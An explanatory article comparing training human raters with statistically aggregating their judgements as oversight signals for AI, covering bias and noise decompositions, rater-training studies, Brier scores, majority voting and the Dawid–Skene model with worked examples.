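# Training better human overseers versus statistically combining many imperfect ones

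## Human judgements as oversight signals, and how they go wrong

An oversight signal is a human judgement that developers use to train, evaluate or monitor an AI system. Raters are the people who supply these judgements, including annotators, labellers and crowd workers. They make mistakes, and an AI system trained on their judgements tends to reproduce those mistakes. An organisation that wants a more reliable signal has two broad options. It can improve the quality of individual raters through instruction, feedback or the use of experts, or it can collect several judgements of each item from the raters it has and combine them with a statistical rule. Both options long predate chatbots, and much of the best evidence on them comes from people who forecast political events.

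### What raters supply

The simplest judgement a rater can give is a label, which puts an item into a category such as "abusive" or "spam". Developers use labels to train classifiers and as answer keys when they test a model. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two responses to the same request. A score places a single item on a scale. For example, raters scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for PluriHarms, one of two datasets that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues re-analysed in *Position* (2026).

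Raters can also state a probability, for instance that an answer is correct or that an event will happen by a certain date. Forecasts of world events are convenient for research because researchers can later grade each one against what happened, which they can't do with ratings of how helpful a chatbot's reply is.

Whether raters score items or compare them in pairs determines which of their errors affect the result. A lenient rater who adds ten points to everything distorts a set of scores, but still picks the same winner from any pair. In *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical treatment of panels and committees, Arbuzov (2026) likewise notes that when the same judges score every model on a leaderboard, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change the ranking, while a bias towards particular models can.

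Comparisons matter so much for language models because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score any response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. Raters never see most of the responses scored in this last step. The reward model scores them instead, with whatever leanings the raters' choices had. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that benchmarks, content moderation and harm ratings also treat human ratings as ground truth, as does the more recent use of language models as judges in place of people.

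### Bias, noise and information

Bias is error in the same direction across many judgements. Noise is variation in judgements that is unrelated to the true answer. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) explain the difference in *Noise* with a bathroom scale. A scale that generally reads too heavy is biased, and one whose reading depends on where you happen to put your feet is noisy.

A third property is information, the extent to which a judgement varies with the true answer. A scale stuck at 70 kilograms has no noise, and in a household whose average weight is 70 kilograms it has no bias on average, yet it is useless because its reading is the same for everyone.

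*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) quantifies all three. In each round, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability that both tosses land heads. Without further information, the right answer is 0.25. A forecaster who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36 every round, which is bias. A second forecaster learns the result of the first toss, and so says 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These answers vary with the truth, so the variation is information. A third forecaster hears the result of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss. This person's answers also vary between 0 and 0.5, with the same average and the same spread, but the variation is pure noise. Nobody could tell the second forecaster from the third without knowing the outcomes. Scatter among raters is therefore a poor measure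 of noise by itself, since some of it may reflect things that one rater knows and another does not.

Psychologists use the word "bias" more loosely, to include overconfidence. Satopää and colleagues treat overconfidence as a product of noise, because random error pushes individual forecasts too far towards 0 and 1. They keep "bias" for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. By their definitions, a course that its designers call debiasing may mainly reduce noise.

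Errors also differ in whether they persist. One teacher might mark every essay five points low, while another might give the same essay 62 before lunch and 70 after it. Arbuzov separates error that recurs in all of an evaluator's judgements from "occasion noise", which arises afresh with each judgement. Recurring error includes both error shared by all evaluators and quirks particular to some of them. Arbuzov calls all of it "bias", but notes that Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors use that word only for the shared error and count personal quirks as noise.

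Much of this disagreement comes from differences in who does the judging. A strict teacher who marks every essay biases the marks. But if each essay goes to a teacher drawn at random from a staff that is half strict and half lenient, strictness varies from essay to essay and acts as noise. For a panel of different people, then, bias is the leaning they share, and noise includes their personal quirks as well as occasion noise.

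Occasion noise can be large. Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme case in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, where one rater saw the same greeting and the same stock reply three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, they looked at 281 cases where one rater judged two differently worded requests with the same meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The PluriHarms comparison mixes occasion noise with sensitivity to wording, which may well be a lasting trait.

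Inconsistency and bias can also occur together. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A project that treats such raters' inconsistency as random noise may therefore bias its results towards permissiveness. The finding does not show which half is right, though, and part of the difference may arise because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

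### The two routes

Training can change raters' judgements by reducing their bias or noise, or by leading them to use evidence they had ignored. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a typical example in *Developing expert political judgment*, a tutorial of less than an hour that taught volunteer forecasters, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. Replacing ordinary raters with experts is part of the same approach, because it also aims to improve individual judgements. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, call the search for experts a natural remedy for biased forecasts, but note that expertise is ill defined and often hard to identify, and that experts in some fields are not especially accurate.

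Aggregation combines raters' judgements without changing them. The simplest rules are the mean, for scores and probabilities, and the majority vote, for labels. These rely on errors cancelling out, so if everyone guesses too high, the average is too high. More elaborate rules estimate how reliable each rater is, or give more weight to raters with a good record. Others adjust the pooled answer. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, consider forecasters who all say 0.6 based on different evidence. Someone with all that evidence could be much more confident, so a good rule may move the average towards 1.

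Training and statistical aggregation can be used together. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which a US intelligence research agency had five university groups compete to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The researchers' own group taught forecasters several techniques, including averaging several of their own estimates before answering, which is itself a form of aggregation. The group then pooled the forecasts by algorithm. They credit the combination of psychology and statistics with the best forecasts two years in a row. On a limited budget, however, an hour of a rater's time can go into either training or more judgements, and simple algebra shows what is gained from each.

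### What averaging removes

Let the true score of an item be t. Each rater i reports t + b + eᵢ, where b is a bias that all the raters have in common and eᵢ is that rater's noise, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of k such reports misses the truth by b + ē, where ē is the mean of the k noise terms. The square of this is b² + 2bē + ē². Over many repetitions the middle term averages to zero, because ē does. If the noise terms are independent, the last term averages to σ²/k, the variance of a mean. That leaves:

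expected squared error = b² + σ²/k

Suppose raters score 6 points too high on average on a 100-point scale, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 12. One rater has an expected squared error of 36 + 144 = 180, and the average of nine raters has 36 + 16 = 52. Now suppose the project can afford one of two training courses, one that would halve every rater's noise and one that would halve the bias.

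| Raters averaged | No training | Noise halved | Bias halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 180 | 72 | 153 |
| 4 | 72 | 45 | 45 |
| 9 | 52 | 40 | 25 |
| Very many | 36 | 36 | 9 |

Which course is better depends on how many raters the project will average. With a single rater, the course that halves noise leaves a squared error of 72, against 153 for the course that halves bias. With nine raters the noise course is worse, 40 against 25, because averaging has already removed most of the noise. Halving the noise saves three quarters of σ²/k, and halving the bias saves three quarters of b², so the two courses tie when k equals σ²/b², here 144/36, or four raters. The tie comes at a larger k when raters are noisier relative to their bias.

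In the table, one rater with half the noise has an error of 72, the same as four untrained raters averaged. If three extra judgements per item cost less than the course does per item, a project has no reason to run the course to reduce noise. Extra raters cannot replace the course for reducing bias, however, because no number of them brings the error below 36. A large panel can even hide the bias. The average of a hundred of these raters has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points around a value 6 points too high, so a second panel of a hundred would nearly reproduce the first, and their agreement could easily be mistaken for accuracy.

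All this assumes independent noise, which requires asking different people. Suppose that 108 of the 144 units of noise variance come from lasting personal quirks and the other 36 from the occasion. If nine people each judge the item once, their average still has an expected squared error of 52. If one randomly chosen person judges it nine times, the expected squared error is 36 + 108 + 36/9 = 148, because repetition averages out the noise from the occasion but not the person's quirks. Arbuzov writes that averaging "stops at what the judges share", so it also fails to remove mistakes that many raters make on the same items.

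### The Brier score

The usual measure of error for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it occurs and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 in either case.

The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability to be q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

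Bias, noise and information all enter the score, and the coin example shows how. In that example Satopää and colleagues measure information as the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and noise as whatever remains of the forecasts' variance. Expanding the square then gives, on average over many rounds:

Brier score = variance of the outcome + bias² + noise − information

Two tosses of a fair coin both land heads a quarter of the time, so a forecaster who always says 0.25 scores the variance of the outcome, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A forecaster who wrongly expects 60% heads scores about 0.20. One who knows the first toss scores 0.125, and one who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first toss scores 0.25, the same as someone who always says 0.5. In this case, noise raises the score by exactly as much as the same amount of information lowers it. Separating bias, information and noise in real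 forecasts requires a statistical model, and Satopää and colleagues built one for tournament data.

There are two versions of the score. The one above runs from 0 to 1. The original, from 1950, adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including "it does not happen", and runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Mellers and colleagues use the original version, as does *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015). Chang and colleagues also use it, because the newer version is proper only for questions with two outcomes. Satopää and colleagues analyse only yes-or-no questions and use the 0 to 1 scale. For such questions, a score on the 0 to 2 scale is exactly twice the score on the 0 to 1 scale, so a percentage improvement is the same on both.

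## How training changes a rater

Rater training usually combines a written guide, worked examples, practice on items with known answers, perhaps an entrance test, and later reminders. These parts correct different errors, and a course can reduce one error while making another worse. Most experiments on rater training come from outside AI. Their raters scored employees, medical students or actors in training videos, and researchers usually compared their ratings with scores that a panel of experts had agreed on beforehand.

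### The parts of a programme

Written guidelines address differences in how raters read a scale. If raters aren't told whether a polite refusal can count as a helpful answer, each will decide alone, and their scores will vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. A guideline gives them a common rule, but words such as "clear" or "adequate" still need interpreting. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of specialist dog handlers, a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some of the raters. A wrong guideline can do more harm than a vague one, because it may lead all the raters to make a mistake that only a third of them made before.

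Worked examples show raters how scoring criteria apply to particular cases, and the choice of cases matters. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of training for examiners who watch students in the health professions perform clinical tasks. In one of these studies, 80 examiners scored excellent performances more accurately than borderline ones, so a course that shows only obvious successes and failures probably trains raters where they need it least.

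The review also covers a randomised trial that Yeates and colleagues published in 2026, with 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. In a 35-minute session, one group watched an excellent and a borderline performance, learned how experts had scored them and why, and discussed them. Both groups then scored two new performances, one borderline and one good. Overall, the training made no significant difference, but it improved accuracy on the borderline performance and reduced the variability of the examiners whose scores lay furthest out. These were secondary results, but they fit the idea that examples help mainly at the level of quality they illustrate.

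Practice with feedback on gold items, whose correct answers are already known, can expose misunderstandings that raters do not know they have, provided they commit to an answer before seeing the right one. Edwards and colleagues interviewed 16 medical examiners for a 2025 study, also in the review, and found that examiners engaged less with a performance when they already knew the panel's score. Some dismissed the score when the reasons for it did not convince them. *Rater training* tested the components of a course separately, with a stricter control group than earlier work, and attributes improved accuracy to repeated practice ratings.

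Someone has to know the answer to a gold item, so gold items tend to be easier than the items on which raters most need practice. Gold items also cannot be used with some sources of preference data. For example, OpenAI occasionally shows ChatGPT users two replies to their question and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that the company does not control what users ask, so it cannot insert questions with known answers. It also cannot require users to judge the same pair twice to check their consistency.

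A qualification test uses gold items to select raters rather than teach them. It is meant to screen out people who lack the skill or do not try, but short tests do this badly. If applicants must get 16 of 20 items right, someone who gets 70% of such items right in the long run will pass about 24% of the time, and someone who gets 85% right will fail about 17% of the time. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, these rates fall to about 2% and 7%. Even a long test only measures how people perform when they know the result counts, and a test made of clear cases will admit raters who misjudge unclear ones.

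Raters' standards can drift after the course ends. To catch this, periodic recalibration has raters score some common items again and compare the results with the standard. Institutions that run clinical examinations commonly require refresher training, but none of the studies that Thampy and colleagues reviewed tested it. The studies in their review also disagree on how long the benefits of a first course last. Two found benefits at one month, while others found none at four days or at two months. If recalibration doesn't include gold items, raters who discuss their differences may simply adopt the view of the most confident person.

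Raters can also get help while they work. LabelAId, a system presented by Li, Zhang and colleagues in 2024, uses a crowd worker's behaviour to estimate whether the label they have just placed is likely to be wrong, and if so shows them a hint. The researchers built it into Project Sidewalk, a website where people mark obstacles and missing kerb ramps on images of streets. In a study with 34 participants, those who received the hints placed a higher share of correct labels and were no slower. Such hints target lapses and forgotten rules, so raters don't have to remember a course. But the system cannot warn raters about errors it fails to detect, and a mistaken hint may lead a careful rater to abandon a correct label.

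### Teaching a common standard

Frame-of-reference training combines several of these parts. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 for people who rate employees' performance. The trainer defines each quality raters must score, such as leadership, and describes the behaviour that earns a high, middling or low score. Raters then score a practice case, discuss their scores, and learn which score was correct and why.

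Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled the early studies and found an average effect on accuracy of d = 0.83, where d is the difference between the trained and untrained averages in standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, had over four times as many studies and found d = 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and about 69% on the second. The second estimate is more reliable because it rests on more studies. It may still overstate the effect, since *Rater training* criticises past experiments for weak control groups, which made an improvement easy to show.

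Researchers often divide a rater's accuracy into four components, following a scheme Lee Cronbach published in 1955. One component, elevation, is how close a rater's overall average is to the experts' average, so it reflects uniform leniency or harshness. The other three measure how well the rater separates good performers from poor ones, easy qualities from hard ones, and each person's strengths from their weaknesses. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reported gains from frame-of-reference training on these three but not on elevation.

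Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on another measure, the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores on each quality. A constant error doesn't affect a correlation, so a rater who scores everyone ten points too high can still correlate perfectly with the experts. Frame-of-reference training therefore seems to add information more dependably than it removes bias. For a project that already averages many raters and whose remaining problem is their shared bias, the meta-analyses are less encouraging than the headline effect suggests.

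Bernardin and Buckley expected the training to help raters with unusual standards most. Stamoulis tested this prediction and did not find that pattern in accuracy. However, a 2023 trial with 36 physical therapists, included in Thampy and colleagues' review, found that the training did not help raters who were already accurate.

### Warning raters about their errors

Rater-error training is an older approach, in use by the 1940s. The trainer describes faults such as leniency (giving nearly everyone high marks) and halo (letting a general impression influence every separate score), then tells raters to avoid them. Many studies found that raters' later scores showed less halo and leniency. Researchers assumed that such ratings were also more accurate, but by Stamoulis's account only three studies published before 1981 had checked. Accuracy did not improve in any of them, and in one, by Bernardin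 and Pence, it sometimes fell. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979), another of the three, found that training significantly reduced halo but did not improve accuracy.

The usual explanation is that the warnings teach raters a new habit of responding. Suppose a chatbot's answer deserves 8 out of 10 for both accuracy and clarity. A rater who has just been warned about halo may find two equal scores suspicious and give 8 for accuracy but 5 for clarity. Over many answers, the two sets of scores become less correlated, and measured halo falls. But if good answers tend to be both accurate and clear, the new scores understate a real correlation. A warning about leniency can likewise lead raters to give low scores to a group that deserved high ones.

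In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and then had them rate people on video. Accuracy training raised accuracy and reduced leniency. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. People who took both courses rated less accurately than those who took accuracy training alone, so error training seems to have undone part of the benefit. Together, these studies give good evidence that error training does not improve accuracy, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

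The underlying mistake was to treat halo and leniency as signs of inaccuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (Murphy and Balzer, 1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of these errors and measures of accuracy. Murphy and Balzer recommend against using the error measures to judge accuracy indirectly. A project that screens its raters for suspiciously high or uniform scores makes much the same mistake, and it may reject people who are simply rating good answers.

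### Debiasing with games and videos

People can learn more about biases without rating any better. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, divided 85 psychology students among four courses and an untrained group. Students who had studied rating errors knew more about biases afterwards. But the group whose course combined lessons on errors with training in observation and common standards came closest to the experts in scoring an employee's work.

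Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested how much a single training session could change behaviour. The US agency that ran the forecasting contest also funded this work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts, including confirmation bias (seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes) and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure one considers). In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned adults in Pittsburgh to watch a half-hour video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three of the biases and suggested remedies. The game put players in situations that provoke the same three biases, then showed them how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems.

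Participants took bias tests before training, right after it, and again online 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. In the first experiment, 196 of the 243 laboratory participants completed the follow-up; in the second, 192 of 238 did. Their bias scores fell as follows.

| | Straight after training | At follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, game | 46% | 35% |
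| Experiment 1, video | 19% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, game | 32% | 24% |
| Experiment 2, video | 26% | 19% |

In the first experiment, people who watched the video learned more about recognising biases than people who played the game. Viewers' average score on a 100-point knowledge test rose from 35 to 69, while players' rose from 36 to 59. Yet players reduced their own bias by more than twice as much. Morewedge and colleagues suspect this was because the game provided personal feedback and practice, though it also took twice as long.

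Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the overall fall in bias could come from taking similar tests repeatedly. The comparison between game and video is still sound. A result from the first game makes the concern about repeated testing more serious. The game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the tests covered three others as well. Straight after training, players had improved about equally on both sets (d = 0.78 and 0.79). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the forms they had studied and 0.65 on those they had not. The researchers take the gain on untaught forms as evidence that the lessons generalise. That may be right, but it is odd that the improvement lasted better on the forms the game did not teach.

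### Whether the lessons transfer

A more basic objection is that people apply such lessons when a test reminds them to, but forget them at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the training carried over to other settings among graduate business students in Paris. Nearly all of the 318 students on a course volunteered to play the first of the two games, in sessions spread over 20 days. In one of their ordinary classes, with different teachers and no mention of the game, they also decided whether a racing team should enter a race. The exercise is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Engine failure is nearly certain in the cold, but students can see this only by comparing a chart of races with engine failures to a second chart of races without them. Students looking for reasons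 to race can miss the danger by stopping at the first chart.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had, a drop of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. One version of the paper's abstract gives 29%, which does not match these figures. Among students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference was not significant, but with only 57 students in the second group, the study could easily have missed some fading of the effect.

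The students chose their own sessions, so keener or more careful people might have played earlier. Those who had played did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game itself could have caused that. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score, grades and other differences. They also looked only at the 94 students who played within three days before or after the exercise, because these students should have been more alike. In this group, 48.0% of trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of untrained ones.

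These checks remove much of the worry about selection, but the "field" test still took place in a classroom and measured a single decision. That decision invited the general kind of bias the game covers, and most of the trained students still showed it. Raters instead make many similar judgements in a row, often quickly, and other studies add little evidence on whether such training would help them. A systematic review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found 12 studies that had adequately tested whether debiasing lasts for at least two weeks, and only one that had adequately tested whether it carries over to other tasks.

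### Agreement and accuracy

A project that does not know the right answers can measure how closely its raters agree, but not how accurate they are. In the model from the previous section, subtracting one rater's score from another's cancels both the true score and the shared bias and leaves only noise, so agreement is the same whether the bias is zero or 50 points.

Suppose a course cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 12 points to 6 but also makes every rater harsher, increasing their downward bias from 2 points to 12. The course looks successful because the typical gap between two raters halves, but the expected squared error of a single rater rises by about a fifth, from 4 + 144 = 148 to 144 + 36 = 180. For the average of nine raters, it rises more than sevenfold, from 4 + 16 = 20 to 144 + 4 = 148, so the project would have done far better to skip the course and average the untrained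 raters' scores.

Training makes some raters harsher. Pell and colleagues found that examiners who had taken a half-day course gave lower marks and passed fewer students than untrained examiners, but they did not compare the marks with a benchmark, so the course may have made examiners more accurate or merely stricter. Weitz and colleagues made that comparison using videos of 242 medical students, and found that physicians who had attended a 90-minute workshop were stricter than untrained ones but no more accurate. In a third study in Thampy and colleagues' review, six raters in Tanzania became more consistent over a three-day course, but they often gave average scores to performances scripted as excellent.

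Training that improves raters' judgement can also reduce their agreement. For example, an answer might have a subtle flaw that should lower its score to 4. Before training, all the raters miss the flaw and give the answer 9. After training, half of them spot it and give 4, while the rest still give 9. The raters now disagree, but their average has fallen from 9 to 6.5, which is closer to the correct score. Anyone who looked only at agreement would conclude that the training had failed.

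Even studies that measure accuracy mostly measure how well raters agree with an expert panel. That is a reasonable standard when the experts know the subject well and have had time to discuss each case. But if the panel is wrong about an item, training teaches raters the same error, and the study counts a correct answer as a mistake.

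## Estimating the truth and each rater's reliability together

Agreement among raters can help show which of them are less reliable, but it cannot reveal a bias they all share. If one rater keeps contradicting colleagues who mostly agree with each other, that rater is most likely the one making mistakes. A latent-truth model formalizes this reasoning by treating the correct answers as unknown and estimating them together with each rater's reliability, so a project can decide whose judgement to trust without first collecting gold items. Researchers usually test such models against a plain majority vote.

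### When a majority beats one rater

Majority vote takes the answer that most raters gave. Suppose that an odd number k of raters answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever more than half of them are, which happens with probability

Σ C(k, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, summed over m from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m raters out of k. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting does harm, and the majority of nine is right just 27% of the time. With equally good raters, then, a majority improves on one rater only if each does better than chance.

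Even then, the majority's answer is not always the best guess. Suppose that 20% of posts are abusive and that raters label any post correctly 70% of the time. Before anyone votes, the odds that a post is abusive are 1 to 4. A two-to-one vote for "abusive" amounts to one net vote, which multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 and raises the probability to only 37%. "Harmless" is still the better guess, and it takes a unanimous vote of three to make "abusive" more likely than not. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) proved that if all raters have the same error rate, below one half, majority vote is the best possible rule exactly when the share of "yes" items lies between that error rate and one minus it. The example fails this condition because the share is 0.2 and the error rate is 0.3.

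Differences in accuracy between raters cause a bigger problem. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 79% of the time. The project would do better to use only the most accurate rater, but it doesn't know which one that is.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to find out from the labels alone. They were working on patient records, where observers can give different answers about the same patient and the true answer may not be available. Their model has three ingredients:

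- Each item i belongs to one true category, which nobody observes.
- A share π(c) of all items belongs to category c.
- Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry θⱼ(c, a) is the probability that the rater answers a when the truth is c.

A confusion matrix contains more information than an accuracy figure. Suppose a moderator labels 95% of abusive posts as abusive, but also 50% of harmless ones. An "abusive" label from this moderator raises the odds of abuse by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95/0.5), while a "harmless" label lowers them by a factor of ten (0.05/0.5 = 0.1). Although the moderator is heavily biased, their "harmless" labels are informative, and the model uses them. A rater who clicks at random gives each answer with the same probability whatever the truth, so their answers don't change the odds. A rater who has misread the instructions and reverses every answer is as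 useful as a perfect one, provided that the other raters' answers make the reversal apparent. The model can therefore correct a bias specific to one rater, whereas a majority vote can only outnumber that rater.

To connect these quantities with the labels, the model assumes that raters err independently once the true category is given. If the truth were c, the probability of all the labels on an item would then be the product of the raters' individual probabilities. Since the truth is unknown, the model adds up this product over the possible categories, weighting each by its share. Multiplying the results for all items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole set of labels:

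L = ∏ᵢ Σ_c π(c) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(c, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is rater j's label for item i, and the inner product covers only the raters who judged that item. Fitting the model means finding the shares and confusion matrices that maximize L. There is no direct formula for them, because the best confusion matrices depend on the true categories, which must themselves be estimated using the confusion matrices.

### Two alternating steps

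Expectation-maximization, or EM, gets round this circularity by starting from a rough guess, typically the majority vote, and then alternating between two steps.

The expectation step takes the current shares and confusion matrices as given and works out how probable each category is for each item:

P(item i is c) = π(c) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(c, yᵢⱼ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all categories

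Suppose that yes and no are equally common, that one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 says yes, and that two raters with an accuracy of 0.6 say no. If the truth is yes, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds for yes are therefore 4 to 1. Equivalently, the strong rater's yes multiplies the odds by 9 and each weak rater's no multiplies them by 2/3, and 9 × (2/3)² = 4. The model therefore assigns yes a probability of 0.8, although two of the three raters said no.

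Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a fitted Dawid–Skene model is a weighted voting rule, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out. The strong rater's vote has weight ln 9 (about 2.2), and each weak rater's vote has weight ln 1.5 (about 0.41), so it takes six weak raters voting together to outweigh the strong one.

The maximization step goes the other way. It takes the probabilities of the categories as given and re-estimates the raters:

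θⱼ(c, a) = total of P(item i is c) over the items that rater j labelled a, divided by its total over all the items that rater j judged

The new π(c) is the average of P(item i is c) over all items. This is ordinary counting, except that an uncertain item counts partly in each category. The item in the example counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no, so the strong rater's yes counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a mistake.

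The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood, which is why Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". However, it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and which solution it reaches depends on the starting guess.

A small example in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that alternating between the two estimates is powerful but depends on where it starts. Three workers judge whether pairs of listings describe the same product, and worker 2 skips the first pair.

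| Pair | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Different | – | Same | Same |
| 2 | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| 3 | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| 4 | Different | Same | Different | Different |
| 5 | Different | Same | Different | Different |
| 6 | Different | Different | Same | Same |

Majority vote gets pair 6 wrong and ties on pair 1. Zheng and colleagues apply a simpler method than Dawid–Skene, with one weight per worker and definite answers instead of probabilities. It breaks the tie in favour of "same" and compares each worker's answers with the results. By that count, workers 1, 2 and 3 made three, two and one mistakes, so they get weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. In the next round, worker 3 outweighs the other two on pair 6, and all six answers are correct. If the tie had gone the other way, each worker would have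 had two mistakes, and the method would have given all three the same weight despite worker 3's greater skill. One tie matters much less with hundreds of items.

### What the model takes for granted

The model's first assumption is that each item has a single true answer. If raters disagree because they hold different values, the model still treats one side as mistaken. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* that estimates of ability may be biased against raters with valid minority views.

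The assumption that raters make errors independently is stronger than it looks. It allows some raters to be much worse than others, but it fails when the same misleading question fools two of them, and the model then treats one misunderstanding as two pieces of evidence. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the model's key assumption and describes the model as a simplified but very useful version of reality.

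Raters also need to judge some of the same items. The model measures each rater against other people's answers, so it has almost no evidence about a rater whose items nobody else judged. For yes-or-no questions, two raters are too few. They can produce four combinations of answers, and because the frequencies of these add up to one, the data supply only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of items whose true answer is yes and two error rates for each rater. A third rater brings both counts to seven, so three raters are the minimum.

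Even with many raters, the labels alone cannot distinguish a competent crowd from one that is systematically wrong when the true answers are reversed. Suppose we swap the category names in a fitted model, so that every item it classified as a yes becomes a no, and swap the shares and the rows of each confusion matrix to match. Raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 now have accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, yet every combination of answers is exactly as probable as before. Assuming that raters are, on the whole, better than chance resolves the ambiguity. Starting from the majority vote builds in this assumption. Wullschleger and colleagues argue that a swapped solution would then be likely only if more than half the labels were wrong, in which case the data would be of little use anyway.

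A project can also build it in by giving the model a prior preference for accurate raters, or by supplying some gold items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) does both. Its raters are two language models that classify how developers used AI, and 400 human annotations set the starting values. The results depend heavily on these additions, because agreement between only two classifiers could not determine their error rates by itself. Cai and Li face a similar ambiguity when people compare AI responses, since a 60% preference for one model could come from attentive users and a slightly better model or from careless users and a much better one.

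### Too many unknowns per rater

The confusion matrix is flexible, but the number of unknowns to estimate grows quickly with the number of categories. Each rater has two unknowns with two categories, 20 with five, and 90 with ten. Crowd workers often contribute far too few labels to estimate these reliably. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) analysed a dataset of opinions about the weather in which 461 workers chose among five categories and supplied fewer than four labels each on average.

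With so few labels, the maximization step can produce absurd estimates. A rater who has judged three items and matched the consensus each time gets an estimated accuracy of 100%, so in the next expectation step their vote has infinite weight against any rater with a lower estimate.

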